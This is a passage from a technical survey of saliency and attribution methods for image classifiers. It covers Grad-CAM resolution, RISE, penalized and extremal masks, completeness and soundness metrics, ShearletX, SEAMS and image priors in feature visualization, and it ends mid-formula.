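Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, separated the averaging error from the receptive-field error. They trained a version of VGG16 whose last grid has 14 rows and permanently cut the connections between the bottom nine rows and the classifier. Those nine rows lie over the bottom 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows, but the receptive fields of the remaining cells reach well below the cut, so only the lowest 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the cut.

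Each test image showed one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For each map, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed the square root of the summed squared scores in the strip, as a percentage of that for the whole map. A uniform map would get 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on images assembled from ImageNet photographs and 21.6% on generated ones, so it marked an area that the classifier could not use. It did so because its averaging gives each channel a single weight, which applies to connected and disconnected cells alike.

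HiResCAM scored exactly 0% because the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell. But its enlarged map was always blank from pixel row 89 down, which is over 61% of the image, even though pixels in rows 89 to 170 could change the classification. The scores were correct for the cells, but misleading about which parts of the photograph could affect the result.

### What a coarse map can support

On a standard ResNet50, the 49 Grad-CAM scores add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before the negative ones are set to zero, so they measure exactly how much each cell contributed. A blocky map can therefore show accurately that the cells over the upper left contributed most, without adding anything to the scores. Whether the upper left of the *photograph* mattered depends on how closely each cell reflects the part of the image beneath it. An investigator can check this by covering that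 area and running the network again.

A bilinear overlay also shows differences within a cell that Grad-CAM didn't compute. Suppose a bird's eye and beak lie under the same cell, and the neighbouring cell on the beak's side is brighter. The overlay will give the beak a higher score than the eye, although Grad-CAM computed only one score for both. If the highlighted area seems to follow the curve of the head, that curve also comes from the interpolation. Grad-CAM's large explanation gap on ImageNet networks is consistent with this, since enlarging the map can't restore the fine detail of the raw gradient.

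### RISE enlarges its masks first

RISE also interpolates seven-by-seven grids, but it does this before the network runs, to make its random masks. The masks' soft edges therefore affect the network's output, whereas Grad-CAM interpolates after the network has finished.

Enlarging a weighted average of grids gives the same result as averaging the enlarged grids with the same weights. If every mask had the same alignment, the finished map would therefore contain only 49 independent numbers. The original method also shifts each mask by a random number of pixels, which provides measurements at more positions, but each measurement still covers patches about as wide as a cell.

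Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested which components of RISE account for its scores. They left out the random shifts and compared over 300 combinations of components on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Their measure is the average class probability when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, minus the average when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first.

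The formula that turns the network's outputs into scores made little difference. With thousands of random masks, the formulas of RISE, LIME and SHAP (a relative of LIME) had results of 25.6%, 25.8% and 24.0%. The choice of masks mattered more. A scheme that starts with masks covering almost nothing or almost everything lowered the RISE formula's result to 17.8%.

How the image was divided and the smoothing of the finished map also had an effect. The table shows averages over all other settings. The SLIC algorithm groups nearby pixels of similar colour, so its segments tend to follow the edges in the photograph.

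| Segments and smoothing | RISE formula, one score per segment | RISE formula, score per pixel | LIME formula, one score per segment | LIME formula, score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | 15.9% | 17.6% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Grid, Gaussian blur | 15.8% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| SLIC, Gaussian blur | 18.0% | 18.8% | 17.4% | 18.2% |

The scores per pixel are weighted averages of the scores per segment, so they contain no further information about the network. They still did better in every row. One possible reason is that they reflect how strongly the masks covered each pixel. Another is that the test removes tied pixels in an arbitrary order, and smoothing breaks the ties so that removal spreads outwards from the highest scores. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Song and colleagues found that blurring alone can raise scores on related tests.

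Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, report a more extreme case. They explained networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers from 64-by-64-pixel images. The last grid of one network, Swin-Tiny, was two by two, so its Grad-CAM heat map had only four values before enlargement. Deletion scores for Grad-CAM on three networks ranged from 0.432 to 0.525, while RISE scored about 0.1 (lower is better). RISE may have an advantage because, like the deletion test, it covers parts of the image. When Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels with blur instead of zeros, the order of the network families reversed.

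### Looking for real resolution

A finer grid does not necessarily contain more detail. *FeatUp* (2024) notes that removing a network's last strides produces more cells, but the result stays blurry because each cell's receptive field is still large. FeatUp runs the network on slightly shifted, flipped and zoomed copies of a photograph, then looks for a fine grid that reproduces all the coarse ones when shrunk. The copies supply new measurements, as RISE's shifts do. However, FeatUp also uses the photograph's colours and edges, so a crisp outline in the map may have come from the photograph.

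FeatUp evaluates heat maps with *Average Drop*, which measures how far the class probability falls when the image is masked using the map (lower is better). The coarse map scored 10.69, bilinear interpolation 10.24, and FeatUp's two versions 9.83 and 8.84. Bilinear interpolation adds no information about the network, yet it achieved about half of the first version's improvement over the coarse map and a quarter of the second's.

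*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) introduces FG-CAM, which traces the scores back through the network instead. It divides each cell's score among the cells that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a cell with a score of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1, the two sources get 7.5 and 2.5. Because FG-CAM follows the network's connections, it avoids the assumption about the pixels beneath a cell, although ignoring negative contributions is also a design choice.

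On a 56-by-56 layer of VGG-16, FG-CAM had an Average Drop of 19.65, compared with 83.80 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Grad-CAM is a weak baseline here because it is known to work badly on early layers. FG-CAM scored 18.69 on a 14-by-14 layer, so its finer map did almost as well as its coarser one, but the test doesn't show that the extra detail was correct.

Wall and colleagues' Winsor-CAM adds up enlarged maps from all convolutional layers and limits the influence of dominant ones. On DenseNet121, its overlap with the outlined object was 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. But that result used the best setting for each image, and the best single setting reached 44.5%. Overlap is also a poor measure of faithfulness, as Draelos and Carin argue, because a network may recognize a train by its tracks, which lie outside the train's outline.

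*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) introduced RefineCAM, which enlarges maps from several layers to the size of the image and multiplies them together. An early layer's map may have 56 by 56 cells, each covering 16 pixels, but it is noisy. A pixel's final score is high only if every layer gives it a high score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. An important region that one layer misses is therefore lost, even if the other layers mark it.

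Domeniconi and colleagues also built a dataset with known answers. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate, so the shape must supply the evidence. The networks may not use the whole shape, however, since one corner may be enough to identify a triangle.

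They used these images to choose a measure. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed most with the known answers among those they compared, and Average Drop agreed least. ARCC combines a ROAD score with how similar the map stays when the network sees only the highlighted parts, and how little of the image the map highlights. They then used ARCC to test RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows four of the five methods they refined, all applied to an early layer.

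| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

RefineCAM improved 13 of the 20 combinations of method and network, but the comparison is with unrefined maps from the same early layer, not with the last-layer maps most people use. Some of the gain in ARCC could also come from higher contrast rather than from finding the right pixels, because multiplying maps tends to darken their faint parts. When Domeniconi and colleagues instead brightened the faint parts of one Grad-CAM++ map without changing the order of its pixels, its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

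## Penalties on roughness and size in learned masks

RISE relies on many random masks, while mask optimization gradually adjusts a single mask until it hides the evidence for a class or preserves that evidence while hiding almost everything else. Without restrictions, this optimization tends to exploit quirks of the network, so researchers add penalties that keep the mask small and smooth. These penalties make masks more legible, and Gupta and colleagues found that they also make it harder to construct a convincing mask for an answer the network rejected.

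### The objective of Fong and Vedaldi

Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose removal stops a network from recognizing an object. Their mask m is 1 where the photograph stays as it is and 0 where a heavily blurred copy replaces it. The optimizer minimizes the sum of three terms:

(class probability of the masked image) + λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|³

The class probability falls when the mask hides evidence for the class. The optimizer averages this probability over small random shifts of the photograph, so a mask that works only in perfect alignment barely lowers the average. The λ₁ term is an L1 penalty on the hidden area. In the λ₂ term, ∇m stands for the differences between neighbouring mask values.

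Fong and Vedaldi call the λ₂ term TV, but they cube the differences, so it penalises a sharp edge more than a gradual slope. A single step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. Ordinary TV would add 1 in both cases.

The mask also has only 28 by 28 cells, which software enlarges eightfold in each direction and blurs. The optimizer therefore adjusts 784 numbers instead of 50,176, and the enlarged mask cannot contain detail much finer than a cell.

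In their standard settings, λ₁ is 0.0001 and λ₂ is 0.01, so roughness is penalized far more heavily than size. If the sums run over the 784 cells, hiding a sharp-edged square ten cells wide adds 0.01 to the loss for its area and 0.4 for its 40 edge steps. Such a hole gives a lower loss than a soft-edged one only if it lowers the class probability by nearly 0.4 more.

The roughness penalty is highest for small objects, relative to the area hidden. A square n cells wide has an area of n² and an edge of 4n, so it has two edge steps per hidden cell when it is two cells wide, but only 0.2 when it is twenty cells wide. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to mark very small objects and attributed this to the size and roughness penalties.

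A penalized mask can still hide an object that people would not expect. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask hid a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each object by hand, the spoon affected the network's output more. They suspected that ImageNet photographs with this label contain more spoons than jars, and the ones they examined supported this.

### Drawing with a mask

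Without these restrictions, a mask can add evidence that is not in the image. Suppose a photograph shows a white wall with a brightness of 1, and grey pixels with a brightness of 0.5 replace the hidden ones. The masked image then has a brightness of 0.5 + 0.5m at each pixel, so an optimizer that controls m can produce any picture in shades between grey and white. If that picture is of a frog, the network may classify the image as a frog. Blur is harder to exploit in this way because a blurred white wall is still white, but in images with edges, the mask can still control which ones stay sharp.

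Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their penalized masks relied on fine detail. They blurred the masks further, converted them to binary shapes, and used the shapes to hide parts of 5,000 photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur. All three replacements lowered the class probability quickly, although the optimizer had used only blur. The effect therefore didn't depend on fine detail in the mask or on one replacement. But the test is weak evidence that the masks covered the right region, since removing any solid patch tends to harm recognition.

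Masks learned with these penalties can still reveal that a photograph was altered to fool a network, even though they are too smooth to show the fine pattern that fools it. Fong and Vedaldi slightly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them. The masks for these photographs differed enough from masks for unaltered ones that a second network learned to tell them apart with 93.6% accuracy.

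### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, argue that trading off the model's output, mask area and smoothness in a single objective has no clear meaning, because the three have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Their *extremal perturbations* fix the area in advance, at 10% of the image for example, and look for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score.

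To enforce a 10% area, the program sorts the mask's values and penalizes any difference from a list that is 90% zeros followed by 10% ones. This penalty has a weight too, but Fong and colleagues make it so large that the area is effectively fixed.

The program builds a smooth mask by spreading each point on a coarse grid into its surroundings in a fixed pattern, called a kernel, and keeping the largest value where the spreads overlap. With a kernel of 0.5, 1, 0.5, the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Ordinary blurring with the same kernel, scaled to add up to 1, would give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, leaving no pixel fully visible.

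Fong and colleagues repeat the search for mask areas from 5% to 80% and report the smallest one that reaches the network's score for the whole photograph. This shows that no smaller mask of the same kind would be enough, provided the optimizer finds the best mask of each size. A smaller but rougher mask might still be enough.

The fixed kernel imposes a stricter prior than a penalty does. In the 2017 objective, enough evidence could outweigh the roughness penalty, but here the search excludes rough masks entirely. Fong and colleagues describe the optimization as free of tunable settings, but the kernel's width still reflects an assumption about how finely the network's evidence can vary.

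For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher for "porcupine" than the whole photograph did. The rest of the scene may have counted against that class, or the mask may have added evidence for it, and the class score alone can't show which.

### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues address this problem by using the same procedure to try to justify a wrong answer. They borrow two terms from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. For masks, *completeness* is the ability to justify the label the model gives, and *soundness* is the inability to justify any other label.

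To measure both, they request a mask for each label. Let f be the probability that the network gives the label on the full image. Let g be the mask's insertion score for that label, starting from a grey canvas. Then:

completeness = min(g / f, 1)

soundness = min(f / g, 1)

The mask fails to justify an answer the network gives if g is much lower than f, and it supports the label more strongly than the whole photograph does if g is much higher. Gupta and colleagues also set a minimum value for the numerator of each fraction, so that labels with negligible probabilities don't dominate. They take the lowest value across labels for each image, then average these values across images.

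In one of their examples, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". The table compares three ways of making masks, considering only these two labels. Two use Gupta and colleagues' optimization method with different weights on TV, and the third uses a network that Phang, Park and Geras trained to produce masks. The scores come from unrounded figures.

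| Source of the masks | Insertion score for "desk" | Insertion score for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Masking network | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

An ordinary insertion test measures only the score for "desk" and would rank the masks with a weak TV penalty higher. But with that penalty, the same method also gives "desktop computer" a score more than twice the network's own. The stronger penalty lowers the score for "desk" by 0.05 and almost halves the score for "desktop computer".

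### Results on Imagenette and ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues keep the pixels of a photograph that the mask selects and replace the rest with pixels from a random training photograph, so the kept pixels must outweigh the other photograph's content. Their objective includes L1 and total variation (TV) penalties. They learn the mask as a 56 by 56 grid and upsample it fourfold.

The table gives results for a ResNet50 on 1,000 Imagenette photographs. The *saliency metric* uses the smallest box that contains the highlighted pixels. The score is better when the box is small and the network still classifies its contents confidently.

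| Map | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV and upsampling | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| TV without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 | −1.18 |
| Weak TV with upsampling | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| Method of Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
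| Random scores | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Centred blob | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.97 |

Removing upsampling raised completeness by 0.02 and cut soundness by 0.26. Weakening TV had a similar effect. The less regularized masks also scored better on the other three measures, so without soundness, these results would have given no reason except appearance to use upsampling or TV.

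Both less regularized versions were less sound than random scores. An optimizer with enough freedom can construct a mask that supports the label it is given, whereas a random map isn't fitted to any label. The 2017 method of Fong and Vedaldi was also less sound than the random map despite using TV and a coarse grid, so these devices don't guarantee soundness. Gupta and colleagues tested a popular reimplementation of this method that differs slightly from the original.

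They describe the loss of completeness as small, but it was larger for a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet. That experiment considered only the network's two most probable labels and used a higher floor for soundness, so its scores are not directly comparable with the Imagenette scores.

| Regularization | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Upsampling only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
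| TV only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

TV produced most of the effect, and adding upsampling to it changed little. Together they reduced completeness by about a quarter but roughly quadrupled soundness, which suggests that justifications for wrong labels weakened much more than those for right labels. If the penalties had merely made the optimizer less effective, both should have weakened about equally. This comparison is approximate because both scores are averages of ratios. Results on the other measures were also more mixed on ImageNet, where TV improved deletion and the saliency metric but lowered insertion.

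### Why shuffled inputs still benefit

The improvement could arise because networks rely on coherent objects, which smooth masks resemble. Gupta and colleagues proved a theorem that shows another possible cause. The theorem concerns a linear classifier that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive.

Suppose the products are 2, −1, 2, −1, 2, −1. They total 3, so the answer is "yes". A mask that can keep any two entries can also support "no" by keeping two of the −1s, which total −2. If the mask must keep two neighbouring entries, their total is always 1, so it can support only the right answer.

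The order matters, because if the products were 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, the last two entries would justify "no". The theorem avoids this by shuffling the input. In a long shuffled input, a long enough stretch is a random sample of the products, and its total very probably has the same sign as the total of all the products. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries and with 1/γ², where γ measures how decisive the classifier's output is. Halving γ makes the required stretch about four times as long. The theorem also assumes that no single entry dominates.

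Shuffling removes any resemblance to objects, so the benefit comes entirely from restricting the choice of masks. An input with 1,000 entries has 991 stretches of length ten, but more than 10²³ sets of ten entries. A misleading mask is much less likely to exist among so few candidates.

Real photographs are not shuffled, which can make the penalty less effective. If all the evidence for a wrong label lies in one place, as in the second ordering, a smooth mask can isolate it easily. The theorem therefore explains how TV can improve soundness but doesn't predict how much it will help with a particular photograph.

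### False justifications that survive

Even with TV, the optimizer found masks that strongly supported some wrong labels. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network assigned "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for a photograph of a bird, but a mask optimized for "frog" with TV reached an insertion score of 0.71. A mask optimized for "cat" on an image of a ship reached 0.18. On a stricter version of the CIFAR-10 test, even a TV weight of 0.1 raised soundness only from 0.10 to 0.19, while completeness fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

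The frog mask correctly shows that hiding parts of this bird makes the network classify it as a frog. But the mask is a poor explanation of the network's output for the whole photograph, and soundness is measured against that output.

High soundness also does not directly show that the mask for "bird" marks the right pixels. If a procedure can construct evidence for "frog", it could have constructed its evidence for "bird" in the same way, and high soundness removes that one reason for doubt.

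### High scores without real justifications

A method can score well on soundness simply because it never tries to justify unlikely labels. The masking network of Phang and colleagues returns the same mask for every label, and its soundness of 0.84 on Imagenette matched the best result of Gupta and colleagues. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method reuse the top label's mask for every label, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall. They call this "cheating", though a method's designers may do it unintentionally.

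To detect methods that reuse one mask for every label, Gupta and colleagues measure completeness on labels other than the network's top choice, counting only images where the second choice has a probability of at least 0.01. Such methods score badly on this measure. In photographs of elephants and zebras together, the masking network highlights both animals whichever label the user asks about, while the masks of Gupta and colleagues separate them.

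The centred blob in the Imagenette table is a stronger reason for caution about insertion scores. It is a Gaussian bump in the middle of the frame, with no information about the network or the photograph, yet its insertion score of 0.74 equalled that of the best-balanced masks. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to photographs with the object in the centre. To test this, they built a version of Imagenette from the corners of the photographs.

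| Map | Insertion, original → corners | Completeness, original → corners | Soundness, original → corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV and upsampling | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Centred blob | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.36 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

The blob's completeness and soundness fell more than those of the optimized masks, as the centring explanation predicts. But its insertion score fell by only 0.02 more than theirs and stayed almost as high. The corner crops are large enough to contain the middle of the original photograph, so the blob may still have covered much of the object. It may also have scored well on insertion because it is a solid patch. Completeness and soundness both use insertion scores, so any bias towards patches could affect them too. Gupta and colleagues recommend using these two measures as a sanity check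 alongside other tests, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

### Fine detail under a smooth mask

A smooth mask can locate a harp in an image but can't separate its strings from the child playing it. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, 2022) argue that smooth masks keep a lot of irrelevant background because the relevant pattern often overlaps with it. Their method, ShearletX, avoids smoothness penalties and masks a multiscale directional representation of the image instead of its pixels.

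The *shearlet transform* rewrites an image as a sum of simple patterns, many of them short, elongated strokes, each with its own position, width and direction. ShearletX assigns each pattern a mask value, replaces the masked-out part with noise, converts the result back into pixels and runs the network on it. The optimizer maximizes:

(class probability) − λ₁ × Σm − λ₂ × Σ|kept image|

The λ₁ term limits how many patterns the explanation keeps, and the λ₂ term limits their total brightness in the image, which removes blurry areas that the network doesn't need. The remaining picture is the explanation, often a few edges and textures. Its colours can differ from the photograph's if the network doesn't depend on them.

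Kolek and colleagues define an explanation artefact as an edge that the mask created. Their *hallucination score* counts these edges:

hallucination score = (edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

If a photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300, of which 20 are not in the photograph, the score is 20/1,000, or 0.02. They prove that masking shearlets can't create new edges in an idealized continuous image, and expect this to hold approximately for digital images.

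They also measure how efficiently a mask preserves the prediction by dividing the share of class probability it retains by the share of image information it retains. A mask that keeps 90% of the probability and 10% of the information scores 9.

Kolek and colleagues compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had very high hallucination scores, and one produced an artificial barn in a photograph. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but its worst cases were far better than those of the unconstrained masks. It was also more efficient than smooth masks under all three definitions of image information. Under one of those definitions, the unconstrained masks were the most efficient, so judging masks by efficiency alone can favour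 those with artefacts.

The near-zero hallucination scores of smooth masks are not strong evidence that they are faithful, because a smooth mask adds almost no sharp edges. A mask that kept the whole photograph would score exactly zero. The score also misses false evidence assembled from real edges. When one network misclassified a photograph of hangers as a crab, ShearletX produced a crab-like pattern from the photograph. Kolek and colleagues interpret this pattern as what the network detected. They may be right, but a method that can select individual strokes might also produce a crab from photographs in which the network detected none. Running ShearletX on labels that the network rejected would help to show whether it does.

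### Testing masks on altered images

A mask can also contain fine detail without TV or a coarse grid if it has to pass a more demanding test during optimization. SEAMS, introduced by Trędowicz and colleagues in July 2026, learns a mask with one value for every pixel. It replaces the hidden pixels with a mixture of two copies of the photograph, one blurred and the other heavily distorted by rotation, swirling and recolouring. It then randomly crops, rotates, blurs and recolours the combined image before passing it to the network. A delicate pattern that fools the network in one exact position is unlikely to survive these changes. Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts were a milder version of the same idea.

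Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's method. On one vision transformer, SEAMS retained an average class probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for DAVE and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. A mask therefore doesn't need to be smooth to preserve the model's answer. The gap may be this large partly because the test always keeps 10% of pixels, and a mask with few intermediate values provides little basis for ranking them. On a subset of 100 images, SEAMS scored 79.6% after 50 optimization steps but 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues suggest that the longer search made the mask sparser, so it ranked fewer pixels.

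These scores measure something close to completeness. SEAMS may gain some soundness from its objective, which penalizes any increase or decrease from the network's original output. In the desk example, a mask that raised "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29 would add to the loss. But for a label with a probability near zero, almost any small mask would satisfy the objective, so the method could appear sound without explaining anything about that label.

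### When a sparse explanation suits the network

Penalties on size encourage explanations that leave out evidence. In photographs of several similar objects, such as strawberries in a basket, SEAMS often marks only one or a few. Trędowicz and colleagues defend this as correct, because one strawberry can be enough to preserve the network's answer. The mask faithfully shows what is *sufficient* for that answer, but a reader who took it as showing everything that influenced the network would wrongly conclude that the other strawberries had no effect.

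A sparse mask can still reflect the network more than the prior. For class probabilities, SEAMS masks from different random starts had an average correlation of about 0.84 on each of two networks. Masks for the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.27 between the two networks. If the size penalty and the photograph had determined the masks, those from the two networks should have been much more similar.

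Gradient methods can use a sparsity prior too. Sparse MoreauGrad adds an L1 penalty to a smoothed form of the gradient. For a linear model, this penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every score and sets any score smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, gradient scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0 and 0, which is a fair summary of a model that relies mainly on one input. But if a model adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 each, the same penalty gives a blank map, even though the inputs together may determine the answer.

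SSplain, which Sunger and colleagues developed for retinopathy of prematurity, has a stricter prior. It keeps at most half of the non-black pixels in an image and confines the mask to blood vessels. The second restriction has little effect for their classifier, because its input shows only the vessels on a black background. SSplain multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so a black pixel stays black whatever the value is. As a result, the method can't test whether an area where vessels are missing influenced the diagnosis.

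Some of the evidence for SSplain partly reflects the method's own assumptions. Sunger and colleagues report that its selected pixels form longer connected stretches of vessel than those of other methods, but the TV penalty encourages such connected stretches. The search also starts from a mask that copies the brightness of the image, so the mask contains some anatomical structure before the network influences it. On small photographs of clothing, SSplain had the best insertion results, but two methods without a smoothness penalty did better on deletion.

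Trędowicz and colleagues explained a different classifier for the same disease, using photographs of the retina in which the vessels had not been isolated. Their masks marked vessels, but also plume-like areas along the border between retina with vessels and retina without them. The masks did slightly better than SmoothGrad on a deletion test, but the difference was not statistically significant. If this classifier uses the border, a mask confined to vessels would leave out part of its evidence, though the same restriction does little harm with the classifier Sunger and colleagues studied.

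## Image priors in feature visualization

In feature visualization, the optimizer sets every pixel, so it has even more freedom to exploit quirks of the network than when it optimizes a mask, which can only hide parts of an existing photograph. Researchers limit this freedom with *image priors*, which make the picture more legible but can also make it hard to tell which parts of it reflect the unit being visualized.

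### Activation maximization

The standard method is *activation maximization*, which searches for the image x that gives a unit its highest activation, f(x). *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step of the search as:

x ← x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

The gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the activation, and η sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. The search reaches a *local maximum*, an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image might activate the unit more.

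Optimizing an image to activate a unit without a prior produces mostly noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long optimization usually reveals some of what the unit detects, but fine patterns dominate the image. The checkerboard gradients of strided and pooling layers contribute to these patterns, which seem closely related to the tiny changes that make a network misclassify a photograph. The unit does respond strongly to the patterns, and they are a poor guide to its normal behaviour only because photographs hardly ever contain them.

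Researchers also choose whether to maximize a class's final probability or its *logit*, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The probability of "dog" can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* reports that logits produce better-looking images, but researchers who choose logits for that reason let appearance influence what the image explains.

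### Penalties, blur and random movements

*Feature Visualization* orders image priors from weak to strong. The weakest priors discourage high-frequency detail by penalizing total variation or by blurring the image after each optimization step.

Blurring works like a penalty that grows with frequency. Suppose each blur keeps 99% of a broad wave and 50% of a fine one, while each gradient step adds 1 to the strength of both. The broad wave levels off at a strength of 99 and the fine wave at 1. The fine wave would need a gradient 99 times as large to become as strong as the broad one. Blurring suppresses noise, but it also weakens real edges and textures. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces the problem slightly.

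Another approach is to move the image randomly before each step, so that the optimizer must find an image that activates the unit in many positions. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and changes in scale of up to 5%, followed by a second, smaller shift. If a grid of dots raises a unit's activation by 1 in one position and lowers it by 1 when shifted one pixel to the right, its average effect over the two positions is zero, while a patch of fur has much the same effect in both.

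Shifting and rotating the image slightly during optimization builds in the assumption that these changes shouldn't matter to the unit. If a unit did depend on exact alignment, the finished picture would not show it.

### Searching in a Fourier basis

An image, like a saliency map, is a sum of waves, so a program can adjust the strengths of the waves, which form a *Fourier basis*, instead of the pixels. Broad waves are normally much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so *Feature Visualization* also rescaled the waves to give both equal energy in a typical photograph. A step of a given size in the rescaled coordinates therefore changes the broad waves more than the fine ones.

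This change of coordinates, a form of *preconditioning*, keeps the same images as maxima of the activation. Each image has exactly one set of coordinates in the new basis and produces the same activation as before. At a local maximum, the slope is zero in every direction, and it remains zero after the coordinates are rescaled.

Weighting the waves changes the path the optimization takes, however. If the program multiplies a wave's coordinate by a weight w to get the wave's strength in the image, the objective's slope along that coordinate is w times its slope along the strength itself. Converting the step back into the image multiplies it by w again, so the wave changes by w² times as much as it would without the weight.

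This can lead the search to a different local maximum. Suppose an image contains a coarse pattern of strength c and a fine pattern of strength d, each between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation is 2c + 3d − 4cd. An image with only one of the patterns, at full strength, is a local maximum because adding a little of the other lowers the activation. The table shows the results when the search starts from a blank image and takes small steps.

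| Coordinates | Relative size of the first step (coarse, fine) | Final image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | Fine pattern only | 3 |
| Fine pattern rescaled with w = 0.5 | 2, 0.75 | Coarse pattern only | 2 |

Both rows use the same objective, and the fine pattern still scores better on it. The rescaled search ends at the coarse pattern because it reaches that pattern first.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning is a regularizer or only speeds up the search. Its images came from 2,560 optimization steps, and activations seemed to keep rising with exponentially more steps, so the search had not finished. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off. Either way, the choice of coordinates can favour some images over others without appearing in the objective.

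### Learned image generators

A stronger prior comes from a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images. The optimizer adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so it can find only pictures the generator can make. If a unit responds to a wet nose and the generator has learned to draw whole dogs, the picture may show a whole dog. A viewer can't tell from the picture that the ears and legs came from the generator.

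*DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that the images Stable Diffusion generates from it activate chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the prompt is a bottleneck because information about the unit can reach the image only through the text, and some visual patterns are hard to put into words.

A low activation can show that an image reflects the prior more than the unit being visualized. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized latents inside a diffusion model, which generates an image over many time-steps. At two time-steps, the pictures for one latent clearly showed a human figure, and the strongest activations were 6.7 and 3.4. At a third, the strongest activation was only 1.8, and the pictures were plain, resembling the prior used to steer them. A high activation is less conclusive because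 it does not show that every part of the picture contributed to it.

The strongest prior allows only existing photographs. A researcher then searches a dataset for the images that activate the unit most. These images are realistic, but they can contain misleading correlations. If every photograph of a dog's eye also shows fur, the researcher can't tell from the photographs whether the unit detects the eye or the fur.

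### How much realism to require

Zhou and colleagues describe the trade-off mathematically. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation it produces. They look for a new distribution of images that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to p. Measuring closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions, they prove that the solution is:

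q(x) = p(x) × e^(βs(x)) / Z

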